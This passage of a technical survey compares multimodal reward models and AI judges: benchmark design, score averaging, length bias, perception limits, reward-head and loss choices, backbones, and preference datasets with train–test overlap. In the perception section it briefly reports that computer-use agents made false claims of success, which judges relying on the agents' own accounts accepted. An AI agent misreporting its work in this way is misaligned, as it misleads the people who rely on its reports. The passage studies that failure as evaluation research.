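Chen and colleagues attribute these low scores to length bias, but the way they built the pairs allows another explanation. They used questions that every model writing solutions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, had failed to answer correctly. A judge that can't solve the problem has little basis for choosing an answer without any working. LLaVA-v1.6, an older model that was close to chance on most of the other subtasks, scored highest on these pairs, at 35.5%.

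This matters for the overall ranking because such pairs make up about a quarter of the benchmark (960 pairs, calculated from the published percentages). Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy would rise from 64.8% to about 79%. The comparisons between full solutions of different lengths test length bias more cleanly because they check each judge in both directions.

### Video and computer use

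Video benchmarks have moved towards longer responses and longer videos. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) covers perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety, but its responses average only about 100 tokens (word fragments). *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) uses responses that average 1,143 tokens and takes a majority vote to reduce the effect of answer order. Islam and Song's benchmark has 630 answer pairs about collections of roughly 100 hours of video. They generated the wrong answers by adding visual errors to correct ones, such as a changed colour or gesture. A judge could not detect these errors from the transcript alone.

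In OSReward, a judge reads the record of a single agent run, rather than comparing a pair, and decides whether the agent completed the task. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. A harder subset of 284 runs consists mostly of those on which the annotators disagreed.

### Two averages for one benchmark

VL-RewardBench has two standard scores. Overall accuracy gives every pair equal weight, while the macro average gives every category equal weight. The choice matters because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter judge in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* scored 47.5 on 181 general pairs, 81.0 on 749 hallucination pairs and 66.3 on 317 reasoning pairs. The two averages are:

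Overall: (181 × 47.5 + 749 × 81.0 + 317 × 66.3) / 1,247 = 72.4

Macro: (47.5 + 81.0 + 66.3) / 3 = 64.9

The two averages of the same results therefore differ by 7.5 points. The scores of GPT-4o and of two smaller judges from the same work show that the choice of average also affects comparisons between judges.

| Judge | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| 32B judge trained on captions | 72.4 | 64.9 |
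| 8B judge trained on captions | 68.2 | 60.7 |
| 2B judge trained on captions | 66.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 62.4 |

All three caption-trained judges beat GPT-4o on overall accuracy, but only the largest also beats it on macro average, and its lead there is 2.5 points rather than 6.6.

Papers quote different figures. Li and colleagues recommend the macro average, but *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* leads with its 6.6-point gain in overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report only the macro average, labelled "Avg", when they compare judge types, but report both figures when they test reward heads. Overall accuracy may not be comparable across papers either. For one of Zhang and colleagues' reward heads, weighting the category scores by the usual pair counts gives 68.4, but the reported overall accuracy is 71.2. The papers may have divided the pairs into categories differently.

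The macro average also has a weakness, because it gives a third of the weight to only 181 general pairs, where the margin of sampling error is about ±7 points. The three category scores are more informative than either average.

### The length artefact in the safety column

A single category's score can also distort the total. The public version of Multimodal RewardBench leaves out 500 pairs about toxic content, so its safety score covers only the 508 questions about bias, such as the one about wealth. The better answer to all of them is "unclear", so a judge can get nearly every pair right or wrong depending on whether it tends to favor or avoid that word, whatever the reason.

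*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that the same training recipe gave a safety score of .998 with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and .187 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference came from response length, which correlated positively with score in one judge and negatively in the other, although nothing in the training was meant to teach either preference. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the gap, since a smaller experiment with eight random seeds per model gave average scores of .967 and .569, with little spread.

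The 8B judge beat the 2B judge in every column except safety, but its total was lower, at .659 against .708. Safety alone lowered its total by almost nine points. Without safety and the short image questions, the 8B judge leads by .658 to .602 on the remaining five categories. Chen and colleagues leave the safety column out of their own results because its chosen answer is always the same.

The column also affects comparisons between types of judge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a scalar reward model scored 42.9 on it and a generative judge that reasons at length scored 99.6. Their averages over all seven columns were 64.5 and 82.2, and this column accounts for about eight points of that difference. The generative judge may be better at recognising bias, but the column can't establish that because its 508 questions all have the same answer.

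### The latest standings

Multimodal RewardBench 2 offers the most useful comparison of general-purpose models as judges. The first results appeared in December 2025.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Text and images mixed | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
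| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

Hu and colleagues put human accuracy above 90%. That is somewhat high, because the team had already removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed. The models in the table are more than a year old, and Gemini 4 and GPT-6 models may do better. The 32B caption-trained judge, added in 2026, averaged 59.9, below the leaders and about level with GPT-4o.

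More than half of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 compare two outputs from the same model, and these are harder to judge. On generated images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% when the images came from different models and 70.4% when they came from the same one. The second figure may be more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the judge compares answers that all come from the policy.

Specialised reward models do not outperform large general models on this benchmark. On generated pictures, HPSv3, which was trained on human preferences, scored 60.2%, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.1% with only a prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest that many reward models learned from the output of older image generators. Training still improves a given base model. EditReward scored more than nine points higher at judging edited pictures than the model it was built on.

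On the older benchmarks, small trained judges have outscored the general models that led when those benchmarks were released. In Chen and colleagues' tests, UnifiedReward, a 7B judge, reached 81.6% on VL-RewardBench after further training on public preference data. That is well above GPT-4o's original 65.8%, although VL-RewardBench takes some of its pairs from public datasets that judges may have trained on. The same model scored only 51.2% on M-JudgeBench, so doing well on one benchmark doesn't guarantee the abilities that another tests.

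Newer tasks leave more room for improvement. The best judge in Islam and Song's long-video test scored 75.4%, while people agreed with the intended answer on 93.0% of a sample. In OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy of 27 judges, at 89.7%. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on the harder subset, the same score a judge would get by calling every run a failure.

### Is perception the main bottleneck?

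Kelly and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence that visual perception is a weak point for multimodal models. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

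More reasoning did little to fix these errors. Kelly and colleagues used a measure that requires a model to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. When they raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Longer reasoning helps a model work through a problem, but it may not correct a detail the model misread at the start.

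The 73% figure depends partly on the choice of questions. About 58% of them include an image, and the team built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed. The choice of questions less easily explains why human volunteers were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the models showed the reverse pattern.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found persistent gaps in perception. Models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall scores improved. GPT-6-Astra led on more abilities than any other model but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. A newer or generally stronger backbone therefore may not be better at perceiving every kind of detail.

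Both of these studies tested models that answer questions, not models that judge answers. Li and colleagues studied judges directly and concluded that perception was the main bottleneck. Judges erred on more than 67% of pairs about whether something was present or what it was, compared with 41.8% of reasoning pairs. But the comparison was uneven, because the perception pairs came from the set that four small models had all failed, while the reasoning pairs were not filtered this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not used in the filtering, did better on hallucination pairs (72.5%) than on reasoning pairs (64.2%).

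Some judges also fail to use the visual evidence they are given. Sun and colleagues found that changing which screenshots a judge saw moved average accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. The judges relied mostly on the agent's own account, which helps explain why they accepted false claims of success. In Park and colleagues' experiment with altered visual details, judges likewise often identified a detail correctly when asked about it but still failed to prefer the accurate answer.

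When judging very long videos, models often don't see the evidence they need. Islam and Song found that higher resolution and more reasoning barely helped, whereas a search tool that selected relevant clips raised accuracy by up to 10.5 points. Even the best search tool found the right segments only 37.9% of the time.

Extra reasoning probably does less to fix weak perception than to fix a judge's other weaknesses, so the choice of backbone matters. The evidence doesn't show that perception is the only bottleneck, or the main one for every task. A judge also has to find the relevant part of the image or video and give what it sees more weight than confidently worded text.

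## Building a scalar reward model: backbone, head and loss

A judge's base competence comes mostly from its backbone, but even a capable backbone needs training to judge well. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Chris and colleagues (2025) prompted the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare answers, and it reached 48.0% overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench. They then trained the same model as a scalar reward model, which scored 73.1%. BaseReward (Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reached 82.2% from the same starting model. Part of the gain arises because the benchmark's builders kept pairs that this model's predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, got wrong. Most of the rest depends on the head, the loss, the data and the training settings.

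### From hidden state to score

A vision-language model has three main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a small projector converts them into a form the language model can take in, and the language model processes them together with the words. At each token the language model produces a hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers that carries information about everything up to that point. The reward head, which replaces the layer that chooses words, turns this vector into a score. The simplest head is a single linear layer:

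r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant that cancels out in the Bradley–Terry loss.

Developers often take h from the last token of the response, as in Skywork-VL Reward, because only that token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer. IXC-2.5-Reward instead averages the hidden states of all the tokens (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*). The choice seems to matter little. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on six benchmarks, and the average score was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with the mean of all tokens.

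The developer also decides which parts to train. Zang and colleagues froze the vision encoder and the projector, and trained only the language model and the head on preference pairs. Wang and colleagues froze only the encoder. Freezing protects visual abilities that the backbone acquired from far more data than a preference dataset contains, but it also prevents preference training from improving the encoder. If the encoder produces the same vectors for a yellow jacket and a red one, no later layer can recover the difference. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* freezes the whole backbone and trains only a linear head on one of its middle layers.

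### Training on pairs

BaseReward, IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward all use the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Its gradient is largest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and shrinks toward zero on easy pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining". The loss also gives mislabelled pairs a large weight. If an annotator preferred the worse answer and the model ranks the pair sensibly, the gradient for that pair is close to its maximum.

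This makes cleaning the data worthwhile. Skywork-VL Reward discarded ties and doubtful labels, trained a first reward model on the remaining pairs, and used it to rescore them. Where the chosen response scored low or only slightly above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a replacement. The replacements make the labels clearer, but they may also teach the judge to treat GPT-4o's style as a sign of quality. The final set had about 190,000 pairs, including human comparisons of scientific and mathematical reasoning. About 70% had images.

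The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Too high a rate can erase the backbone's existing abilities, while the model barely learns to judge if the rate is too low. Zhang and colleagues tried four rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ for BaseReward and settled on 3 × 10⁻⁶. IXC-2.5-Reward used 10⁻⁵. Skywork-VL Reward used two stages of two epochs each, first at 10⁻⁵ on image pairs alone, then at 10⁻⁶ with text pairs added. The lower second rate should limit how much the second stage overwrites the first, but the published results include no single-stage run, so whether staging helps is unknown.

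Training can keep widening the gap between two answers' scores after the model ranks them correctly, because the Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero. In a geometry example from the Skywork paper, two answers reach the correct area, π/4, but the reward model scored the clearer one 5.86 and the rambling one −15.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference implies odds of about two billion to one that an annotator would prefer the clearer answer. People don't agree that strongly about style, so the scores are more useful for ranking answers than for estimating probabilities.

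### One layer or several

Zhang and colleagues tested seven reward heads on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 200,000 preference pairs. Heads with more than one layer can apply an activation function between layers, which lets the score depend on combinations of features and not only on their weighted sum. They chose SiLU, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid, so large positive numbers stay almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink towards zero.

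| Reward head | VL-RewardBench overall | Hallucination pairs only | MM-RLHF-RewardBench Acc | MM-RLHF-RewardBench Acc+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 71.2 | 67.4 | 87.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 layers, no activation | 71.7 | 68.8 | 90.0 | 71.7 |
| 2 layers, Tanh | 74.8 | 76.7 | 90.1 | 76.1 |
| 2 layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| 3 layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| 4 layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 63.4 | 88.2 | 73.9 |
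| 5 layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 73.2 | 88.8 | 73.9 |

A second layer could plausibly help because, with an activation between the layers, the head can reward detail only when the answer is accurate. A linear head adds a fixed amount for each feature, so it might reward detail even when the detail is false. But the backbone already has many layers with activations, so it can combine the features before they reach the head.

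The results don't follow a clear pattern either. On VL-RewardBench, a third layer removes nearly all of the gain, a fourth takes the score below that of a single layer, and a fifth brings some of the gain back. Most of the change is on hallucination pairs, while scores on reasoning and general pairs stay within 3.4 points of each other. Two linear layers with no activation can express the same scores as one layer, so the 2.9-point difference between these designs on MM-RLHF-RewardBench must come from how training went, not from what the head can represent. Zhang and colleagues give one score per design and no measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the training. In their later comparison of backbones, the winning head, in what appears to be the same configuration, scores 79.8 on VL-RewardBench, 3.3 points higher than here.

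Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on Molmo2-4B, a smaller backbone, and also chose two layers with SiLU. Their gain was much smaller: the two-layer head averaged 64.8% and a linear head 64.0%, and the two were almost equal on VL-RewardBench (62.1% and 62.0%). Tanh had the lowest average, 60.5%, but the highest score on VL-RewardBench, 69.1%. A two-layer head has only about 2.6 million weights in a model of 4 billion, so there is little reason not to use one. However, the five-point gain in BaseReward's test may not carry over to other backbones.

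### Changing the loss

Zhang and colleagues also tried two common additions to training. The first penalises pairs whose scores don't balance around zero:

λ · (r_better + r_worse)²

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.26, compared with a ranking loss of 0.37. Results generally got worse as the team raised λ from 0 to 0.1. One likely reason is that a response can appear in more than one pair. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C, balancing both pairs requires A's score to be the negative of B's and B's to be the negative of C's. A and C would then have equal scores, even though A should rank above C.

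The second addition, length normalisation, divides each score by the logarithm of one plus the response's length. It is meant to counter a bias towards long answers, but it didn't improve the results. This may be because the Bradley–Terry loss sets no zero point for the scores, and normalisation can favour short or long answers depending on whether the scores are positive or negative. If a one-token answer and a twenty-token answer both score 2, division gives 2.9 and 0.7, so the short answer wins. If both score −2, division gives −2.9 and −0.7, so the long answer wins.

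Zang and colleagues instead filtered the data to control length, removing pairs in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one. A policy trained with the resulting judge averaged 274 tokens per answer on WildVision, a benchmark of requests from real users. Without the filter, answers averaged 361 tokens and the policy scored higher on all four chat benchmarks, including 76.2 against 74.6 on WildVision. The team attributed the higher scores to automated graders' bias towards long answers and kept the filter. They may well be right, but only human ratings could show how much of the extra text was padding.

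Training the model to predict written critiques as well has worked better. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of edited images both to rank pairs and to predict the words of critiques that GPT-5 had written for 200,000 examples. The critique part of the loss had 70% of the weight and the ranking part 30%. The model uses only its reward head when scoring, so it is no slower than an ordinary scalar reward model. Accuracy on EditReward-Bench rose from 79.2% with ranking alone to 85.1% with critiques added. Using plain descriptions of the images instead gave 82.3%, and shuffling the critiques among the examples lowered accuracy to 68.3%, so the text has to fit the example. Some of the gain may come from the smaller model learning GPT-5's abilities through the critiques.

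### Backbone family and size

Zhang and colleagues compared backbones from two families of open models, Qwen-VL and InternVL. The text column averages two benchmarks that contain no images.

| Backbone | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench Acc | Multimodal RewardBench | Reported multimodal average | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 73.8 | 83.0 | 66.4 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.8 | 83.7 | 67.7 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
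| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.1 | 91.8 | 66.2 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8 | 93.5 | 67.1 | 80.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.8 | 92.9 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 69.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL leads on the multimodal average and InternVL3 on text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger backbones give diminishing returns and that models under 10 billion parameters are a good choice when compute is limited.

The reported average understates the benefit of model size because it includes both Acc and Acc+ from MM-RLHF-RewardBench, counting that small benchmark twice. The 32B model scores 2.1 points lower than the 7B model on Acc+, a difference of probably one example. If each benchmark counts once, using Acc, the three Qwen2.5-VL models average 76.4, 80.1 and 82.1. The gain from 7B to 32B is then 1.9 points instead of 0.9, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's lead over InternVL3-8B shrinks from 8.1 points to 4.7. The two models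 score nearly the same on Multimodal RewardBench.

A backbone's skill as a prompted judge may not predict how good a reward model it will make. In the *You Only Judge Once* experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 63.5% when prompted and Molmo2-4B averaged 59.7%. Yang and colleagues then trained both the same way on 73,000 examples, which raised the averages to 65.1% and 64.8%. A developer choosing between backbones would learn more from a short training run on each than from prompting them.

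### Averaging two judges

Two judges with different backbones make partly different mistakes, so combining their scores can cancel some of the errors. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on the same seven datasets and averaged their scores. The pair reached 82.6 on the multimodal benchmarks, counting each benchmark equally, compared with 81.0 for the better judge alone. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on 1,000 sampled examples gave 81.2, and weighting them by their average score margin gave 80.4, both lower than weighting them equally.

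The gain was uneven, with the score rising from 79.9 to 83.4 on VL-RewardBench but falling from 72.6 to 71.5 on Multimodal RewardBench. Averaging raw scores also gives more influence to whichever judge spreads its scores more widely. If one judge scores the first answer 0.8 higher and the other scores the second 2.0 higher, the second answer gets the higher average, even if the first judge is more reliable. And an ensemble of two judges has to process every image twice.

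### BaseReward's final recipe

For the final model, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a two-layer SiLU head and the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They trained on 2.8 million preference pairs, in batches of 128, on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The pairs came from the seven datasets that did best in separate tests, with about 2 million from MMPR. The team also trained a second judge on Qwen2-VL-7B for an ensemble.

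| Judge | VL-RewardBench overall | VL-RewardBench macro | MM-RLHF-RewardBench Acc | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 80.9 | 91.8 | 72.8 |
| BaseReward, two-model ensemble | 84.4 | 82.9 | 92.9 | 73.6 |
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 71.4 | 80.6 | 82.2 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 66.3 | 66.5 | 82.4 | 71.9 |

BaseReward has a large lead on VL-RewardBench. Its comparison leaves out Skywork-VL Reward, but including that model would not have changed the result, since it scores 73.1% overall with a 69.0% macro average. IXC-2.5-Reward is strongest on general requests, where it scores 84.7% to BaseReward's 68.6%, but weak on hallucination pairs, where it scores 62.5% to BaseReward's 92.2%.

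Coding is BaseReward's clearest weakness. It scored 50.3% on the coding pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, about chance, while R1-Reward, which reasons before judging, scored 79.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of coding preferences in their training data. The ensemble reached only 51.2% because it averages two judges that both lack coding ability.

All of these results are weakened because Zhang and colleagues tested the final model on the same three benchmarks they had used to make design choices. They chose the head using VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, and the datasets using those two and Multimodal RewardBench. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If seven heads were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would still beat the average by about 2.7 points.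 Some of the training data also came from MM-RLHF, the dataset behind one of the benchmarks.

This kind of selection probably can't explain a ten-point lead over R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench, but it could explain much of the difference between heads. A benchmark held out until the end would have given a fairer estimate. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with the judge, which is a more independent check.

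### Scoring several responses at once

The model in *You Only Judge Once* reads all the candidates in one sequence. Yang and colleagues put a special token between them, and the head computes a score from the hidden state at the end of each response. Training minimises a cross-entropy loss:

−log( exp(r_best) / Σ exp(r_i) )

The sum runs over all the candidates. With scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.0, where the first response is the best, the fraction is 0.45 and the loss is 0.79. With only two candidates, the fraction equals σ(r_best − r_other), so the loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. The only label the loss uses is which response is best. An alternative loss that used the full ranking did slightly worse, averaging 63.8% against 64.8%.

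The model can compare each response only with the ones before it, so it scores the first candidate on its own and the last with all the others available. The team shuffled the order during training so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position. A response's score can also change depending on the other candidates, which is acceptable for Best-of-N and GRPO because both compare answers to the same prompt.

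Joint scoring improved average accuracy more on one backbone than on the other. On Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and one-at-a-time scoring 54.0%, with the same training data. Molmo2-4B reached 59.7% with prompting alone, which is higher than its one-at-a-time result, so a poorly tuned baseline may explain part of the gap. On Qwen3-VL-4B, joint scoring averaged 65.1% and one-at-a-time scoring 63.0%. One-at-a-time scoring was better by 2 to 4 points on the three benchmarks made of image pairs, but joint scoring was better by 7 to 9 points on the other three, which use video, ask for the best of four responses, or both.

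With the full training set of 436,000 examples, the Molmo2-4B judge averaged 71.2%, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5 prompted as a judge. Moving from the smaller training set to the full one helped most on VL-RewardBench, where the score rose from 62.1% to 82.2%. Overlap with public training data may explain some of that gain. On a new test in which people ranked answers to 240 questions about images, the Molmo2-4B judge picked the best of four answers 62.5% of the time and GPT-5 did so 87.1% of the time. GPT-5 had written some of those answers, which may have helped it. On the video version, both were right about half the time.

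The speed-up is more consistent. The 3.9-fold gain with four candidates came from video, while joint scoring was about twice as fast with images. When the team raised the number of video answers from 2 to 16, joint scoring time stayed nearly constant, while separate scoring time grew in proportion. A judge that scores answers separately could in principle narrow the gap by storing and reusing its computation for the shared image and prompt. The accuracy tests stopped at four candidates, so it is unclear how well joint scoring would rank the larger groups that GRPO often uses.

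## What different preference data teaches a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven datasets, five with images and six with only text, to choose the seven used to train BaseReward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a scalar reward model on one dataset at a time and compared the resulting judges. The backbone stayed the same, so the differences between the judges come mainly from the data, although the datasets range in size from 22,000 pairs to 2 million.

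### Eleven datasets compared

| Dataset | Type | Pairs | VL-RewardBench macro | MM-RLHF-RewardBench Acc | Multimodal RewardBench | Mean of the three | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMIF | Images | 22,000 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 37.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Omni-Align | Images | 120,000 | 46.0 | 61.8 | 30.4 | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| RLAIF-V | Images | 83,000 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 | 70.3 | 67.1 |
| MMPR | Images | 2 million | 78.7 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 64.7 |
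| R1-Reward | Images | 200,000 | 75.6 | 89.4 | 61.7 | 75.6 | 71.2 |
| Ultra-All | Text | 300,000 | 57.1 | 82.3 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 75.3 |
| Ultra-Hard | Text | 63,000 | 56.1 | 82.3 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| SHP | Text | 348,000 | 35.9 | 68.2 | 55.9 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Tulu-3 | Text | 65,000 | 55.1 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 378,000 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 75.2 |
| Mix of smaller sets | Text | 63,000 | 65.6 | 84.7 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 65.1 |

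More pairs didn't reliably make a better judge. SHP is one of the largest sets, but its judge was among the weakest, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poor quality or a lack of variety in the data. Ultra-All and Ultra-Hard come from the same source, but Ultra-Hard keeps only the pairs whose responses differ most in score. The judge trained on Ultra-Hard used about a fifth as much data as the Ultra-All judge, but did almost as well on the image benchmarks and slightly better on text.

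The datasets also taught different skills. The next table covers the seven that Zhang and colleagues kept. The hallucination scores come from VL-RewardBench and the rest from Multimodal RewardBench. Two of RLAIF-V's scores are missing from the published results.

| Dataset | Hallucination | General preference | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 92.4 | 49.2 | 61.6 | – | – | 81.7 |
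| MMPR | 95.5 | 49.8 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 41.8 | 97.7 |
| R1-Reward | 78.4 | 62.4 | 68.4 | 79.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Ultra-Hard | 62.6 | 57.3 | 66.0 | 76.7 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Tulu-3 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 44.0 | 94.7 |
| Olmo-2 | 57.6 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 85.4 |
| Mix of smaller sets | 61.6 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 82.5 |

RLAIF-V and MMPR produced judges that caught more than 92% of hallucinations but did no better than chance on general preferences. A judge trained only on accuracy apparently learns little about which of two accurate answers people prefer.

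The R1-Reward set, which combines pairs from several earlier datasets, helped most with reasoning. The judge trained on it scored 68.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, compared with 60.7% for the judge trained on MMPR and 55.4% for the one trained on RLAIF-V. The R1-Reward judge's high score on MM-RLHF-RewardBench means less because some of its training pairs come from the same collection as that benchmark.

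No dataset helped much with coding. The best score was 57.2%, and the judge trained on MMPR scored below 50%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that specialised tasks like this need their own training data.

### Why text pairs help with images

A judge can learn to evaluate answers about images from preference pairs that contain no images. Zhang and colleagues report a multimodal average of 69.8 for Olmo-2, a text-only set, and 64.0 for MMPR, but these averages don't match their scores for the separate benchmarks. Counting each benchmark once gives nearly equal averages of 70.4 for Olmo-2 and 70.9 for MMPR. Olmo-2 is far ahead on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, slightly ahead on Multimodal RewardBench and 19 points behind on VL-RewardBench. The near tie is surprising because MMPR has five times as many pairs, all from image tasks.

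Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the large amount of safety and mathematics content in the text sets. That can't explain the comparison with MMPR, whose judge beat Olmo-2's on both subjects. Olmo-2's judge led in general preference (by 11.7 points), coding (7.2) and knowledge (6.2). The explanation better fits the comparison with R1-Reward, where Olmo-2 leads by 47 points on safety, but a large safety gap may reflect only a habit of wording or length. R1-Reward averages 69.7 across the other six columns of Multimodal RewardBench, weighted equally, and Olmo-2 averages 67.2.

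When Zhang and colleagues prompted the untrained backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose between answers, it got 58.3% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs and 44.2% of its general pairs right. The judge trained on Olmo-2 got 57.6% and 72.5%. The other three text sets in the table above followed the same pattern, with 60% to 63% on hallucination pairs and 57% to 76% on general pairs. Text pairs therefore seem to have taught the judge to compare two answers, but hardly changed how well it checks them against the picture.

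Text pairs may not help with visual reasoning either. The reasoning scores published for the four text-trained judges repeat their averages, apparently because of a copying error. The reasoning scores implied by their overall scores are between 42% and 60%, well below R1-Reward's 68.6%.

Adding over 2 million image pairs to the training data, however, did not make a judge better at judging text. Zhang and colleagues compared a judge trained on all seven of the chosen datasets with one trained on only the four text sets. Two language models without vision, trained on the same text pairs, beat both at this. The team recommends keeping a separate reward model for text and choosing between it and the multimodal one according to the input.

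*Omni-Reward* gives reason to doubt that this asymmetry is general. Its scalar judge, built on the model MiniCPM-o-2.6, scored 74.3% on text tasks after training only on text pairs, 74.5% after training only on image-question pairs, and 75.3% after training on everything. Image pairs can evidently teach a judge to evaluate text, but they add little once it has enough text pairs. On image questions, the judge scored 54.7% after training only on text and 59.6% after training on images, so text only partly substituted for images. Some recipes now train on text first and add images later.

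### Overlap between RLAIF-V and VL-RewardBench

A more serious problem with the high hallucination scores is that RLAIF-V's training data overlaps with the test data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* searched the training data for prompts and near-identical images that also appear in the benchmarks, and found overlap with 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs, or 26%. The paper's judges fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, while models that had never seen the data got 60% to 64%. That lead disappeared on the other 921 pairs, where one RLAIF-V judge scored 72.7%, slightly less than the 74.7% of a judge trained on edited captions.

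These figures come from the team's own judges, and the audit doesn't break the 326 pairs down by category. We can still roughly estimate how much the overlap could affect the dataset comparison. If all 326 were among the 749 hallucination pairs and Zhang and colleagues' RLAIF-V judge got every one right, it would have scored 86.5% on the remaining 423, which is still high.

But other judges would also do better on the remaining pairs, because the overlapping ones are hard for models that haven't seen them. The R1-Reward judge scored 78.4% on all hallucination pairs. If it got 62% of the overlapping pairs right, it would have scored about 91% on the rest. On these assumptions, RLAIF-V's 14-point lead would become a deficit. The R1-Reward set could also overlap with VL-RewardBench, since both draw on older preference datasets.

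The comparison therefore can't show that RLAIF-V teaches a judge to spot hallucinations better than R1-Reward does. Testing that would require scoring the same judges on the 921 clean pairs. MMPR's 95.5% needs a similar check, because the audit covered only RLAIF-V. The problem also affects finished judges trained with RLAIF-V, including BaseReward, which scored 92.2% on hallucination pairs, and the scalar judge from *Omni-Reward*, which scored 94.2%.

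### Learning several visual tasks together

Most early multimodal judges handled a single task, such as grading answers about photographs or comparing generated pictures. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, argued that learning one of these tasks should help a judge with the others. Checking whether an answer describes a photograph correctly is much like checking whether a generated picture matches its caption. A judge that evaluates single images well should also be better at evaluating the frames of a video.

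UnifiedReward is a generative judge trained from the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-OneVision on 236,000 samples from existing datasets. The samples cover four tasks: understanding images, understanding videos, generating images and generating videos. Some samples compare two outputs and others rate one. The table gives UnifiedReward's accuracy in percent on one benchmark per task.

| Training data | Image understanding | Video understanding | Image generation | Video generation |
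|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| That task only | 47.4 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| That task only, with extra steps | 49.0 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| All four tasks | 66.1 | 84.0 | 70.9 | 79.3 |

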